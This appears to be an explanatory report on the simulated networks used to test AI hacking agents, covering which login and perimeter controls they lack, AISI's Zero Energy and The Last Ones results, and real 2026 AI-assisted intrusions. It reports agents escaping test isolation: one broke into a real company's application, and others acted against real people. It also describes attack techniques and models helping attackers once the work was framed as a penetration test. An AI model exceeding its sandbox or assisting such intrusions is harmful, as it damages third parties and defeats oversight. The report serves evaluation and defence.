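# Login and Perimeter Controls Missing from the Networks Used to Test AI Attackers

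## What login and perimeter controls do, and what a cyber range is

A cyber range is a simulated computer network on which people practise or test attacks and defences. Security teams have long trained on them. Governments, AI companies and university groups now also use them to test AI agents, which are language models that run in a loop with software tools, so they can act over many steps without a person. These tests usually measure how far an agent can get through a company's network on its own, and the results have changed fast. The AI Security Institute, a UK government body that tests advanced AI models, reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two OpenAI models had solved its hardest range in every run they completed.

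Companies protect their internal networks with perimeter controls, which filter traffic from the internet before it reaches their systems, and login controls, which restrict who can sign in, from which devices and how many times they can try. Cyber ranges used to test AI attackers often include few of these controls, so a high score shows what an agent can do once it is inside the network, but not how often it would get that far.

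### One intrusion, from the internet to the central directory

Northmere Freight is an invented haulage company with 400 employees. It runs a website where customers track parcels, a login page that gives staff access to email and internal systems, and an office network of Windows machines. The network relies on Active Directory, Microsoft's central directory, which holds every user account, computer and permission. The servers that run it are called domain controllers. Anyone who gains administrator rights over the directory controls practically every Windows machine in the company, which is why so many intruders target it.

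Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026) divide such an attack into four stages in *AGENTCYBERRANGE*, a set of test networks from Fudan University. In reconnaissance, the attacker finds which of the company's systems face the internet. In web exploitation, the attacker uses a flaw in one of those systems to get a foothold, meaning control of a first machine. Post-exploitation covers everything after the foothold, including gaining higher privileges, collecting passwords and moving from machine to machine. The last stage, reporting, applies only to authorised testers, who write up what they found. For this report, the scheme also needs to include logging in with somebody else's password, which is another way to get the first foothold.

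The first control an attacker encounters at Northmere, during reconnaissance, is an IP reputation filter. It looks up a score for each visitor's internet address, based on the address's past behaviour and owner, and blocks or challenges visitors whose addresses score badly. Attackers respond by using residential proxies, services that route traffic through home internet connections so that it looks ordinary. A bot check looks for signs that a program is driving the browser, either by setting a puzzle (a CAPTCHA) or by measuring how the browser behaves. A visitor who fails gets another puzzle or is denied the page.

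The attacker now probes the parcel-tracking site for flaws. A web application firewall (WAF) inspects each web request and compares it with patterns of known attacks or with a record of normal traffic. It blocks requests that look like attacks before they reach the site. A rate limit caps the number of requests per unit of time from one source, account or key. Above the cap, the server refuses or delays further requests until the period ends. If the site has a serious flaw and a single request that exploits it gets past the WAF, the attacker controls the web server without logging in, so even strict login controls cannot prevent this attack.

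If the site holds up, the attacker may turn to the staff login. Credential stuffing means trying username and password pairs that leaked from other services, and password spraying means trying a few common passwords against many accounts. Account lockout, the oldest defense against guessing, blocks an account for a time after a set number of failed logins. If Northmere locks an account for 30 minutes after five failures, trying a thousand passwords on one account takes about four days. But an attacker who sprays two passwords across all 400 accounts makes 800 attempts without locking any of them. A rate limit of ten logins a minute per address would stretch those 800 attempts to 80 minutes, but only if they all came from one address. The protection these controls give therefore depends as much on whether they count attempts by account or by address as on how strict their limits are.

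When one of the 800 guesses finds the right password, multi-factor authentication (MFA) still requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone or the touch of a security key, and refuses the login without it. Some forms of MFA hold up better than others when an attacker tricks an employee into handing over that proof. Phishing-resistant MFA, such as passkeys and security keys, produces a proof that works only on the genuine site.

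Northmere leaves these checks to an identity provider, a service that checks logins for an organisation's applications, such as Microsoft Entra ID or Okta. The same service usually applies conditional access rules, which allow, challenge or refuse a login according to device, place, application and risk. If Northmere admits only laptops it manages, an attacker with the correct password and code still cannot log in from their own computer. After a successful login, the identity provider issues a session token, a digital pass that lets the user continue without logging in again. An attacker who copies the token can skip the password and the second factor, unless the company uses token binding, which ties the token to one device so that a copy does not work elsewhere.

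An attacker with a foothold in the office network has already passed most of these controls, though some can also apply further in. Active Directory can lock accounts, and some companies require a second factor whenever an administrator logs in to a sensitive server, but many older Windows login methods don't support one. The remaining steps to the domain controller depend mainly on passwords left in files, excessive permissions and unpatched machines.

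Rate limits, lockout, IP reputation and bot checks are mostly friction, meaning they make an attack slower or more expensive but not impossible. A WAF is usually friction too, since an attacker can keep rewording a request until one version passes. A hard barrier is a control that repeated tries alone can't get through, so the attacker has to obtain a secret or find a flaw. MFA can be a hard barrier, depending on how it is set up. A six-digit code has only a million possible values, so an attacker can feasibly guess it unless the system limits the number of guesses.

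### How an AI agent is run in a cyber range

Before ranges, most tests of AI hacking were capture-the-flag challenges, in which the agent connects to a vulnerable server and passes if it finds and returns a string of text hidden there. Ghanem (2025), who builds the institute's tests, described the limits of this format in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*. A typical challenge has a few Linux machines that can all see one another, few real dead ends, and almost never any monitoring. A range should resemble the systems that evaluators worry about. It has firewalls between machines and several operating systems, and the agent may have to go back and use in one part of the network something it learned in another. To build ranges like this, the institute chose to run whole virtual machines on its own physical servers.

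Liu and colleagues, for example, use eight ranges containing 156 machines, of which 43 lie on an attack path and 113 are decoys. Each agent gets an attacker's computer stocked with common hacking tools and a prompt that states the goal. At the hardest setting, the only other thing it gets is the address of an entry point. Easier settings add a map of the network and then a list of specific weaknesses. The agent may take up to 500 steps within two hours. After each run, the software resets the network to the same starting state.

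A program must be able to verify the agent's success. In these ranges, the agent proves control of a machine by leaving a marker file on it, and a marker in a protected folder proves administrator control. The final goal differs between ranges. The UK institute's range The Last Ones divides its attack into 32 steps and counts how many the agent completes, whereas the goal in its successor, Zero Energy, was to recover one administrator's password hash (a scrambled form of the password), as Zorz (2026) reported in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*.

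Scores also vary from run to run. Liu and colleagues tested six systems in mid-2026. The best, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, completed an average of 31.7% of the post-exploitation tasks over three attempts, but 43.9% if a task counts as solved when any attempt succeeds. Many runs are therefore needed to separate a lockout rule's effect on an agent's score from variation of this size.

### Starting outside or inside the network

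A control that an attacker would meet before the agent's starting point cannot affect the result. If the agent starts on a desk computer in Northmere's office, switching the company's WAF, bot checks and staff-login MFA on or off would not change the score. Readers therefore need to know where the agent started before they can interpret its success rate.

Many tests start with the attacker already inside the network. *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?* (2025) placed the attacking machine on the same virtual network as a deliberately insecure Active Directory, a setup penetration testers call an assumed breach. Ghanem said in February 2025 that the AI Security Institute's ranges "currently assume that you've just got initial access". The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, on the Anthropic model that first completed The Last Ones, accordingly limits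 its conclusion to weakly defended systems "where access to a network has been gained". Summaries of such results easily lose that qualification.

Other tests start the agent outside the target network. One exercise in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) used a company network of about 20 machines in seven segments. The agent received a login to its own attack computer and the addresses of the company's internet-facing zone. Starting outside lets a test measure perimeter and login controls, but only if the builder has installed some. The planted weaknesses in this network included default passwords on network appliances and passwords that staff had reused across services. If those logins had required a second factor (MFA), a password alone would not have been enough, so MFA could plausibly have changed the outcome, though a run without it cannot show by how much.

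*PACEbench* (2025) does put a control in the agent's way. It uses web applications that each have one simple, well-known flaw and can be reached only through a commercial-grade WAF. No model solved any of these challenges. That result dates from October 2025 and is weak evidence about the much stronger models of late 2026. The design is still useful because the flaws were easy to exploit, so a failure suggests that the WAF stopped the agent.

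A test that starts the agent outside the network may still exercise only some of the controls. In the web track of *AGENTCYBERRANGE*, agents attack 15 real applications through their public pages, but only six of the 110 flaws are weak credentials, which lockout and MFA directly address. Most of the rest are injection flaws and other faults in the applications' own code, for which a WAF is the more relevant control. A few of the project's internal ranges include a simulated defender that reacts to repeated failed logins, which is perhaps the closest these tests come to lockout.

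A configuration error in Zero Energy also made the two starting points harder to tell apart, because it let the models reach internal services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the institute will test starting outside the network and starting with an existing foothold separately in the next version, which should show how much of the difficulty is in getting in.

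Leaving things out of a range can also put the attacker at a disadvantage. *Synthetic APTs* (2026), a study of AI agents that imitate known hacking groups, points out that techniques aimed at platforms missing from a range cannot appear in the results. A range without a cloud identity provider has no conditional access to stop the agent, but it also has no cloud session tokens for the agent to steal. Nor can the agent deceive employees if the range doesn't simulate any.

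### Why range builders leave these controls out

The clearest reason builders have given for leaving out these controls concerns what they want to measure. Ghanem explained that attackers have many ways to obtain initial access, and that the institute wanted to know whether an agent could then find its way around the network and turn a small foothold into a larger one. The institute had also cut back its experiments on phishing because other evidence for that risk was already good. Starting after initial access is a reasonable way to isolate one skill, but the score cannot be used to estimate how often a complete attack would succeed.

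Builders also say that realistic ranges are scarce because they take so much time and money to build, though they don't give this as a reason for leaving out login controls in particular. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) describes the traditional method, in which experts script the network, its services and the attack scenarios by hand, as slow and expensive. Six senior security experts worked on *AGENTCYBERRANGE*, and Zero Energy took five months to design, build and secure. Ghanem added that the people with the right skills are mostly busy defending real systems. It is safe to infer that builders short of expert time will spend it on the part of the network under test before a login page that the agent starts behind.

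Zorz reported that Zero Energy ran without Credential Guard, a Windows feature that protects stored login secrets, because it worked badly on virtual machines running inside another virtual machine. Nobody has given a comparable explanation for leaving out MFA or conditional access.

The likely reasons for omitting those two controls have to be inferred. MFA needs a person to hold the second factor. Ghanem confirmed that the institute's ranges did not test attacks through users, and *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?* imitated its users only with periodic background network activity. If a builder adds MFA to a network without staff, the agent has nobody to trick into approving a login and can get past MFA only through a technical flaw or a stolen token. If the builder adds scripted employees who sometimes approve a login they should refuse, the result depends heavily on how often they do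 so, and good data for setting that rate are hard to find.

Conditional access normally runs inside a commercial cloud service such as Entra ID or Okta, which a builder cannot copy into a sealed laboratory as they could a Windows server. Using the live service would mean paying for licences, agreeing with the vendor on what the agent may attack, and opening a connection to the internet. Neither Ghanem nor Liu and colleagues mention licences, so how much they matter is a guess. The internet connection has become harder to justify. The AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that agents with internet access took sustained action against real people during a cyber test. The institute then paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and tightened its controls on internet access.

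Repeatability probably matters too. Liu and colleagues list reproducible testing as an aim. SpecterOps, a security company that helped build the UK institute's ranges, has a sales page, *Cyber Ranges for AI*, that advertises known completion paths, comparison with human completion rates and many copies of a range running at once. Several of the missing controls would make results harder to compare. Reputation scores for internet addresses change from day to day, and a cloud vendor can revise its risk rules between one model's test and the next. Lockout is easy to reproduce, but a single 30-minute lockout would use up a quarter of the two hours that *AGENTCYBERRANGE* allows for a task.

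## Two UK government test networks: The Last Ones and Zero Energy

In 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) published results from two simulated company networks. The Last Ones, announced in April, has weak defences and a route through it that the builders planted. Zero Energy, announced in December, has much stronger defences and no planted route. The headline result was three completions in ten attempts on The Last Ones and twelve in twelve on Zero Energy. The institute had decided to build harder ranges because it expected that results on undefended ones would stop showing differences between the best models. Zero Energy is therefore a good place to see which login and perimeter controls a builder includes when the aim is a well-defended network, and whether the agents had to deal with them.

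### The Last Ones

An agent in The Last Ones has to take sensitive data out of a protected internal database, according to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), which reuses data from the AI Security Institute (AISI). No single flaw gives access to the database, so the agent has to survey the network, exploit weaknesses, steal login details and use them to move to other machines. It also has to reverse engineer a program, which means taking it apart to work out how it functions. The attack has 32 steps, grouped into nine milestones. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to get from the first survey to control of the whole network.

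The agent used a standard design called ReAct, in which the model writes out its reasoning, issues a command, reads the output and repeats. It worked from a machine running Kali Linux, a version of Linux that comes with hacking tools, and had some additional software for cyber tasks. Each run could use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of words that language models read and write. The software condensed earlier parts of the record so that these long runs could continue.

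Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, completed all 32 steps in three of its ten attempts and averaged 22 steps across the ten. The other seven attempts therefore averaged about 18 steps. The next-best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged only slightly fewer, at 16, so most of Mythos Preview's lead came from the three runs it finished. Mythos Preview also solved 73% of the institute's expert-level capture-the-flag challenges, which test one skill at a time, so linking many skills together was evidently harder than using any one of them.

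In *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, the institute compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Performance also rose log-linearly with the number of tokens used in a run. Each tenfold increase added roughly the same amount to the score, and the institute saw no plateau. It expected Mythos Preview, too, to do better with more than 100 million tokens. A fixed token limit can therefore make a control look stronger than it is, because an agent forced to make extra attempts may run out of tokens in the test, while a real attacker could pay for more.

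AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished it in three of ten. With so few attempts, the difference could easily be due to chance. Under Fisher's exact test, two equally good models would differ by at least this much about 37% of the time. The newer version of Mythos Preview also completed Cooling Tower, a seven-step attack on an industrial control system that no model had finished before, in three of ten attempts.

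The earlier checkpoint's failure on Cooling Tower shows that a range score reveals little about steps the agent never reached. The checkpoint got stuck among the ordinary office computers before it reached the industrial equipment, and the institute pointed out that the failure was weak evidence about the model's skill with such equipment.

### Defences missing from The Last Ones

The AI Security Institute said its April ranges were easier than real networks because they lacked features that real networks often have, such as active defenders and defensive tooling. Models were also not penalized for actions that would have set off security alerts. An agent could scan every machine and try a stolen password on each without being stopped, whereas a company with good monitoring might have cut it off within the hour. The institute concluded that it could not say for sure whether Mythos Preview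 could attack well-defended systems.

Its published summary does not mention whether the range had MFA, account lockout or rate limits. MFA could have affected the steps that rely on stolen logins, because an agent that took a password from one machine would also need a second factor to log in to the next. Lockout would hinder only an agent that had to guess passwords, since a stolen password works the first time and leaves no failed logins to count.

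The figure of three in ten is the chance of a takeover once the attacker already has access. To get the chance that a complete attack succeeds, one has to multiply it by the chance of getting in:

P(complete attack) = P(getting in) × P(takeover, once in)

Suppose an agent could get into 40% of companies like Northmere Freight, and that requiring MFA cut this to 10%. The share of attacks that end in a takeover would fall from 12% to 3%, but the score on The Last Ones would be 30% in both cases. These entry rates are made up, and neither of AISI's ranges measures them. The calculation also assumes that companies with weak logins are no easier to take over from the inside than other companies, which is probably wrong. A company that neglects its login page is likely to neglect its servers too, and in that case takeovers would not fall in exact proportion to entries.

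In April, the institute advised organisations to apply security updates, control access robustly, configure systems securely and keep comprehensive logs. The advice is sensible, but the range could not show how much each measure would help. The institute planned to build its next ranges as hardened networks with active monitoring, detection software on each machine and real-time response to incidents, and Zero Energy delivered part of that plan.

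### How AISI hardened Zero Energy

Zero Energy simulates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI again built it with SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK government's cyber security authority, helped review the security architecture. The builders used threat modelling, which means working out how somebody might attack a system and planning defences accordingly. According to the abstract of AISI's technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the test aims to find out whether models can discover and exploit an attack path in such a network without help.

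When builders plant an attack route in a range, they know that a solution exists, and an agent that has learned the usual techniques can try them until one works. If they don't plant a route, they can't be sure that the network has a usable hole at all. A failure is then hard to interpret, since the agent may have been too weak or the network may have been sound, but a success is much more impressive.

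Zorz lists several of the network's protections, including three separate Active Directory forests for the company's corporate, management and research systems. A forest is a complete installation of Microsoft's directory with its own administrators, so controlling one does not automatically give control of another. An intruder who took over the research company's corporate forest would still have to find a way into its research forest, whereas Northmere Freight has a single directory to take over.

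Administrators do their privileged work on a dedicated workstation. In many companies, they read email and manage servers from the same computer, so an intruder who infects it can collect an administrator's password. A separate workstation keeps these passwords off the machines that are easiest to infect. Like a conditional access rule, it ties powerful logins to a particular device, but it works as a barrier only if the servers reject administrator logins from anywhere else.

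The network also signed or encrypted its internal traffic. On a network that does neither, an intruder can sometimes intercept a login and relay it to a second server, which then lets the intruder in as that user. Signing makes such tampering detectable. Endpoint protection, software that looks for malicious programs on each machine and blocks them, ran automatically.

Of the protections listed for Zero Energy, single sign-on is the closest to the login controls that ranges tend to leave out. It lets employees log in once and then use several applications. Companies often require MFA at the single sign-on page because one check there covers every application behind it. But single sign-on also works with a password alone, so its presence in Zero Energy is not evidence that the range required MFA. If the range didn't, single sign-on would let an attacker reach more applications with one stolen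 password.

### How the three models performed

Each agent started on a Kali Linux machine connected to the network, with no login for any of the company's domains. It was told only to recover the password hash of the research domain's built-in Administrator account. An attacker can use such a hash without working out the password, because some Windows login methods accept the hash instead. The institute treated the hash as proof of administrative control over the research systems.

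OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra recovered the hash in all 12 of its runs. The median run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. Headlines often quoted the figures for its fastest run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost $50. The model's predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 runs that it finished, at a median of 42.6 hours and $429, and an unrelated infrastructure fault cut short the twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, failed every time. According to Thesis9, the institute acknowledged that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or a different prompt.

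Twelve successes in 12 runs are strong evidence of ability, but they do not establish that the model always succeeds. A model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed in all 12 runs about one time in twenty. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the tests of GPT-6.2 Astra ran from 10 to 13 November. Twelve runs of about 15 hours each would not fit into four days one after another, so the institute must have run several copies of the range at once.

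The institute had expected the range to last, but Constantin quotes the institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, as writing that the models "blew through" the new tests at the first attempt. Both Astra models treated the hardened services as a research problem. They formed hypotheses, ran experiments to check them, and built or repaired their own tools. They drew on cryptography, the inner workings of operating systems, and protocol analysis, the study of the messages that programs exchange. The institute had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges.

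This way of working matters for lockout and rate limits, which restrain an attacker by counting attempts. An agent that finds a new flaw in a service may need few or no login attempts, so lockout might not trigger. But experiments on a running service can take many requests, and a rate limit or a WAF in front of it might have slowed them considerably. The success rates alone do not show which effect would have been larger.

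Another evaluator, Irregular, was more restrained about the same model. It judged that GPT-6 Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but that the capabilities it saw did not extend to successful attacks on fully hardened targets. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* includes results on short challenges that each test a single skill. GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% on simulated network attacks, and GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 94%. On finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, they scored 100% and 85% respectively.

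That conclusion is hard to reconcile with 11 successes in 11 completed runs on a network that AISI had hardened. The two evaluators may have set different standards for a hardened target, or the conditions of AISI's test, which included an unintended shortcut, may have made Zero Energy easier than its design suggests. The published figures are not enough to tell which explanation is right, and both could be true.

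Irregular's scores also help explain how GPT-5.6 Sol could come close to the newer model on short tasks and then fail Zero Energy completely. If an attack required 32 steps in a row and allowed no retries, a model that got each step right 94% of the time would finish it in about 14% of runs, and one that got each step right 99% of the time would finish it in about 72%. Real agents can retry, so their per-step reliability predicts completion less closely. Still, a control that makes several steps slightly less reliable can greatly lower the chance of completing the attack.

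### Conditions that limit the Zero Energy result

The AI Security Institute tested the models with their cyber safeguards disabled, so an ordinary subscriber could not expect to repeat the results with the public versions. These safeguards are the training and filters that make a model refuse or limit help with hacking. Thesis9 reports that OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards for higher-risk requests and keeps a more permissive version for approved security professionals. Disabling safeguards is reasonable when testing what a company's own defences have to withstand.

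The range had automatic endpoint protection but no security operations centre, the team that watches for alerts in a large company, and no person or AI system responded to incidents. GPT-6 Astra's median run lasted nearly two days, during which nobody could disable an account, block an address or disconnect a machine. The institute therefore drew no conclusion about whether the models could avoid detection or keep their access on a live network. Irregular's tests suggest that this gap is important. GPT-6 Astra scored 52% on evading detection, practically the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%. In Zero Energy, a model with a middling ability to stay hidden was at a disadvantage only if the endpoint software caught it.

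The institute had also turned off virtualization-based security on the Windows machines, which favoured the attacker. This group of Windows features includes Credential Guard, which isolates the login secrets of signed-in users but does not protect the directory database on a domain controller, where the hash the agents were after is stored. If Credential Guard would have hindered the agents, it would probably have done so at an earlier step, when they might have collected other users' logins.

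The machines' security updates also predated September 2026, although the tests of GPT-6.2 Astra took place in November. If the agents relied on a flaw that a newer update had fixed, a company that installs updates promptly would have resisted the attack better.

Zero Energy was also laid out differently from most company networks. It was small and entirely on the company's own premises, which the institute noted is unusual today. It had no cloud identity provider, no real users and none of the old, half-forgotten systems that Zorz calls "legacy clutter".

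These omissions made the agents' task harder in some ways and easier in others. The agents had no employees to deceive and fewer neglected machines to exploit, but they also had only a small network to search and no cloud identity provider applying conditional access rules.

The goal was also narrow. The test ended once an agent recovered one hash, which shows control over the research domain, but a criminal would usually go on to steal data or cause damage. The agents had no internet access, so they could not look things up or download tools during a run. The institute called the results "a floor, not a ceiling" and thought that better supporting software, larger budgets or a person steering the agent could improve them. It did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

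The NCSC responded with a blog post, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, which describes the progress of frontier models as changing the risk calculus for all organisations. This is reasonable as a general warning, since the Astra models found their own way through a network that specialists had designed to be secure. But AISI's tests did not measure how much the risk changes for a company with strict login controls, because neither range had the cloud login service, employees and outside starting point needed to do so.

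### The router error and the untested perimeter

The most important limitation for perimeter controls came from a mistake. In the intended design, the agent's machine could reach the company's outward-facing hosts, but an attacker would have had to take over one of them first to reach the internal services and domain controllers.

A misconfigured router let the agents disguise connections from their own machine as connections from inside the company. A correctly configured router would have rejected outside traffic that carried an internal address. The agents could therefore reach the protected systems "without first compromising the external hosts", according to the technical report, as quoted by Zorz. They still had no logins, but the institute judged that they had effectively started from a position of assumed compromise, as if an attacker had already gained a foothold.

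The shortcut let an agent contact the domain controllers directly, without getting past any WAF, login limit or security-key check on the outer machines, so the result could have been 12 out of 12 however strong the perimeter was. The models might also have succeeded without this error, but AISI has published no runs on a corrected version of the range.

Real companies misconfigure their routers too, and finding such gaps is part of an attacker's skill, so the agents deserve some credit for using a weakness that even the builders had missed. But one accidental gap in one simulated network cannot show how often real networks have similar gaps, or what an agent would do at a company without one. To learn the latter, the institute would need runs that start outside a correctly configured perimeter, which it plans for the next version of the range.

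Experts had reviewed Zero Energy's security design, but the mistake was in how one device was configured. A control in the design may therefore do nothing in the running network. Before attributing an agent's score to a WAF or a lockout rule, anyone who adds one to a range would have to confirm that it was working and that the agent could not bypass it.

### Whether Zero Energy had MFA, lockout or rate limits

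Zorz's list of protections does not include MFA, account lockout or rate limits, but the list is explicitly incomplete, so the omission is not evidence that Zero Energy lacked them. The available accounts of the test also do not show whether any agent encountered one of these controls.

Lockout is the easiest of these controls to include, because Active Directory has a built-in setting for it. The agents began without a login, so guessing common passwords was one conceivable way to start. Descriptions of their work mention protocols and cryptography but not password guessing. Lockout may have blocked that easy way in, leaving the agents to find a harder one, or it may have been switched off and the agents had no need to guess. A success rate of 100% is consistent with both possibilities, which have opposite implications for the value of lockout. Counting failed logins and locked accounts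 in each run would help distinguish them.

MFA does not need a cloud service. A company can, for example, require its administrators to use smart cards to log in to its own servers. If Zero Energy had such a requirement, the agents may never have faced it. An attacker who exploits a flaw in the server software, or uses a stolen hash with an older login method, can get in without being asked for a second factor. MFA would have mattered most if the agents had to log in as an employee normally would, and the published descriptions do not establish that they did.

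A rate limit would probably have increased run time and cost before it lowered the success rate. If a limit had doubled GPT-6.2 Astra's median run to about 31 hours, that run would still have been shorter than GPT-6 Astra's, and the number of solved runs might not have changed. Measuring friction on a range this easy for the best models therefore requires looking at time and cost as well as the success rate.

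### Controls reported for four ranges

The table compares AISI's two ranges with two from universities and other research groups: *AGENTCYBERRANGE*, which has web applications and internal networks, and *PACEbench*, which is included for its challenges behind a WAF. "Unconfirmed" means that the available descriptions do not show whether the range has the control. "Out of play" means that the agent could start or move behind the place where the control would normally sit, so the control could not affect the score even if the builders had installed it.

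| Control | The Last Ones | Zero Energy | *AGENTCYBERRANGE* | *PACEbench* (WAF challenges) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's starting point | Inside the network | Outside by design, inside in effect | Public web pages, or a given entry point | Outside, in front of the WAF |
| MFA | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Conditional access | Unconfirmed | No cloud identity provider; dedicated workstation for administrators | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
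| Account lockout | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Partial: a simulated defender reacts to repeated failed logins in a few ranges | Unconfirmed |
| Rate limits | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| WAF at the perimeter | Out of play | Out of play | Unconfirmed | Present |
| IP reputation and bot checks | Out of play | Out of play | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Endpoint protection | Absent | Present | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
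| Active defenders | Absent | Absent | Simulated in a few ranges | Unconfirmed |

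## Real AI-driven intrusions of 2026: the FortiGate and ARTEX campaigns

Attackers who use AI against real companies start outside the network and face whatever login and perimeter controls those companies have. Two sets of intrusions from 2026 are documented well enough to show how attackers dealt with those controls. In January and February, a low-skilled criminal used commercial AI services to break into more than 600 firewalls. From August, criminals and state-backed groups used ARTEX, a free program that runs teams of AI agents. Most of the evidence comes from attacks that worked, and nobody switched a control on or off to see what would change, so the evidence shows much more about how attackers got in than about which controls stopped them.

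### The FortiGate campaign

FortiGate is a firewall appliance made by Fortinet. Many organisations also use it as the gateway to their virtual private network (VPN), which lets staff reach internal systems from home. Administrators manage the device through a login page, which should be reachable only from inside the company or from a few known addresses. *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (AWS, 2026) describes an attack on these pages. Between 11 January and 18 February, a Russian-speaking attacker, probably one person or a small group after money, got into more than 600 devices in over 55 countries.

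The attacker scanned the internet for exposed login pages and tried commonly reused passwords on them. The researchers did not see the attacker exploit any flaw in the FortiGate software. The passwords were weak, and logging in did not require a second factor.

Each device yielded a configuration file containing administrator passwords, recoverable VPN passwords and a map of the network. The attacker then logged in to the VPN as an employee would. In several organisations they took over Active Directory and copied its complete database of credentials. They also targeted backup servers, a common step before ransomware because a victim without backups cannot restore its files.

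If Northmere Freight had such a firewall, closing its login page to the internet would have blocked this way in, and with MFA on that page, a guessed password would not have been enough. MFA on the VPN would have given a second chance to stop the attacker. Account lockout would probably have helped less if the attacker tried only a few passwords on each device, but AWS did not report how many the attacker tried.

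The number of devices attacked is also missing. Six hundred successes would be a 30% success rate against 2,000 devices and 0.3% against 200,000. The 600 figure is also not a count of victims, since some clusters of devices appeared to belong to a single organisation or to a company that manages networks for others.

The attacker used at least two commercial language model services. The attacker used one to write tools and attack plans, with time estimates and expected success rates, and the other for help when stuck inside a particular network. In one case the attacker gave the second service a victim's entire internal layout, including working passwords, and asked for a plan to reach more systems.

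Unusually, there is also a record of what went wrong, because the attacker left their working files on an open server. They noted patched services, closed ports and exploits that did not fit the victim's version of the software. They concluded that one victim's main systems were "well-protected". AWS found that the attacker largely failed at anything beyond the simplest automated attacks and moved on to softer targets when they met stronger defences.

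This is encouraging for a company with good defences, but it overstates what would happen if every company had them, because some of the protection comes from there being easier victims elsewhere. A cyber range has the opposite problem, since the agent has only one network to attack.

The attacker had limited skill and could not debug a failed exploit or adapt when a network differed from the plan. The Astra models did both in Zero Energy, so the failures of early 2026 are weak evidence that the same defences would stop a stronger model. The missing second factor is more informative, because even a stronger model would have needed a way round one.

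### How ARTEX divides the work

ARTEX appeared on GitHub on 26 July 2026, and attackers were using it within weeks, according to *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (Zorz, 2026). The tool's developer, known only as Autumn-27, said it was for authorised security testing.

The operator enters a target and an objective in ordinary language. Cisco Talos' *ARTEX and beyond* (2026) explains that a planner agent breaks the objective into tasks, which worker agents carry out with security tools. The program stores their findings in a shared graph of linked records about the target's systems and weaknesses, so a worker attacking the email system can use a password that another worker found on a web server. If a route fails, the planner can choose another.

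ARTEX has no language model of its own but can connect to many, including Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT models and China's DeepSeek. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), an alert issued on 13 November, reports that DeepSeek's Flash models were the most common on the attackers' installations that analysts examined. These models are cheap and capable, and they complied without visible reluctance when the operator presented the work as a penetration test.

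The developer withdrew ARTEX's code on 8 October after reports of abuse, but copies and a commercial version remained available. Operators control ARTEX through a web page called a console, which many leave open to the internet. Check Point's *Inside ARTEX* (2026) reports 2,557 systems that had hosted ARTEX, of which 1,608 were live and publicly accessible. The FBI reports over 1,600 exposed consoles, probably from the same count, and thinks the total number of consoles is much higher because others are behind firewalls.

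Not all of these consoles belong to criminals. Zorz describes a researcher who was using ARTEX for benchmark tests when the agent escaped its isolated environment and broke into an internal sales application at WorkOS, which provides software for developers. WorkOS responded by blocking internet access to all its internally developed tools.

### How far the ARTEX attackers got

The FBI traced malicious use of ARTEX back to at least August. Some intrusions went from initial targeting to privileged access in under three hours. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run on Zero Energy took more than five hours, and most attackers were using cheaper models, so the real networks were probably much easier to break into than Zero Energy. The FBI's alert does not include how many intrusions reached privileged access or how long a typical one took.

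The attackers range from thieves to spies. Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) names six groups that used ARTEX to speed up work they already did, including reconnaissance and attacks on logins and web applications. The 5 December update to the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026) adds that AI-driven campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure since at least October. By then the FBI had started Countershift, a 90-day defence campaign that Otto (2026) describes in *FBI’s Countershift cyber campaign focuses on thwarting attackers’ use of AI tools*.

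*VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026), by the security company CrowdStrike, describes an espionage campaign by Vapor Panda, a Chinese state-backed group. The group ran ARTEX with DeepSeek and a second commercial model. *China-backed threat group used agentic AI pentesting tool* (Kapko, 2026) reports that it targeted more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries within 11 days. CrowdStrike told Kapko that about 70% of the targets, or roughly 140, were confirmed victims or showed evidence that gave the company moderate confidence of a successful intrusion.

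CrowdStrike confirmed activity after a break-in at far fewer organisations. *ARTEX at Scale* (Trent, 2026) puts the number at nine. The success rate is therefore between about 4% and 70%, depending on how much evidence one requires. Even an exact rate would not show how targets with MFA or a WAF fared compared with those that had neither.

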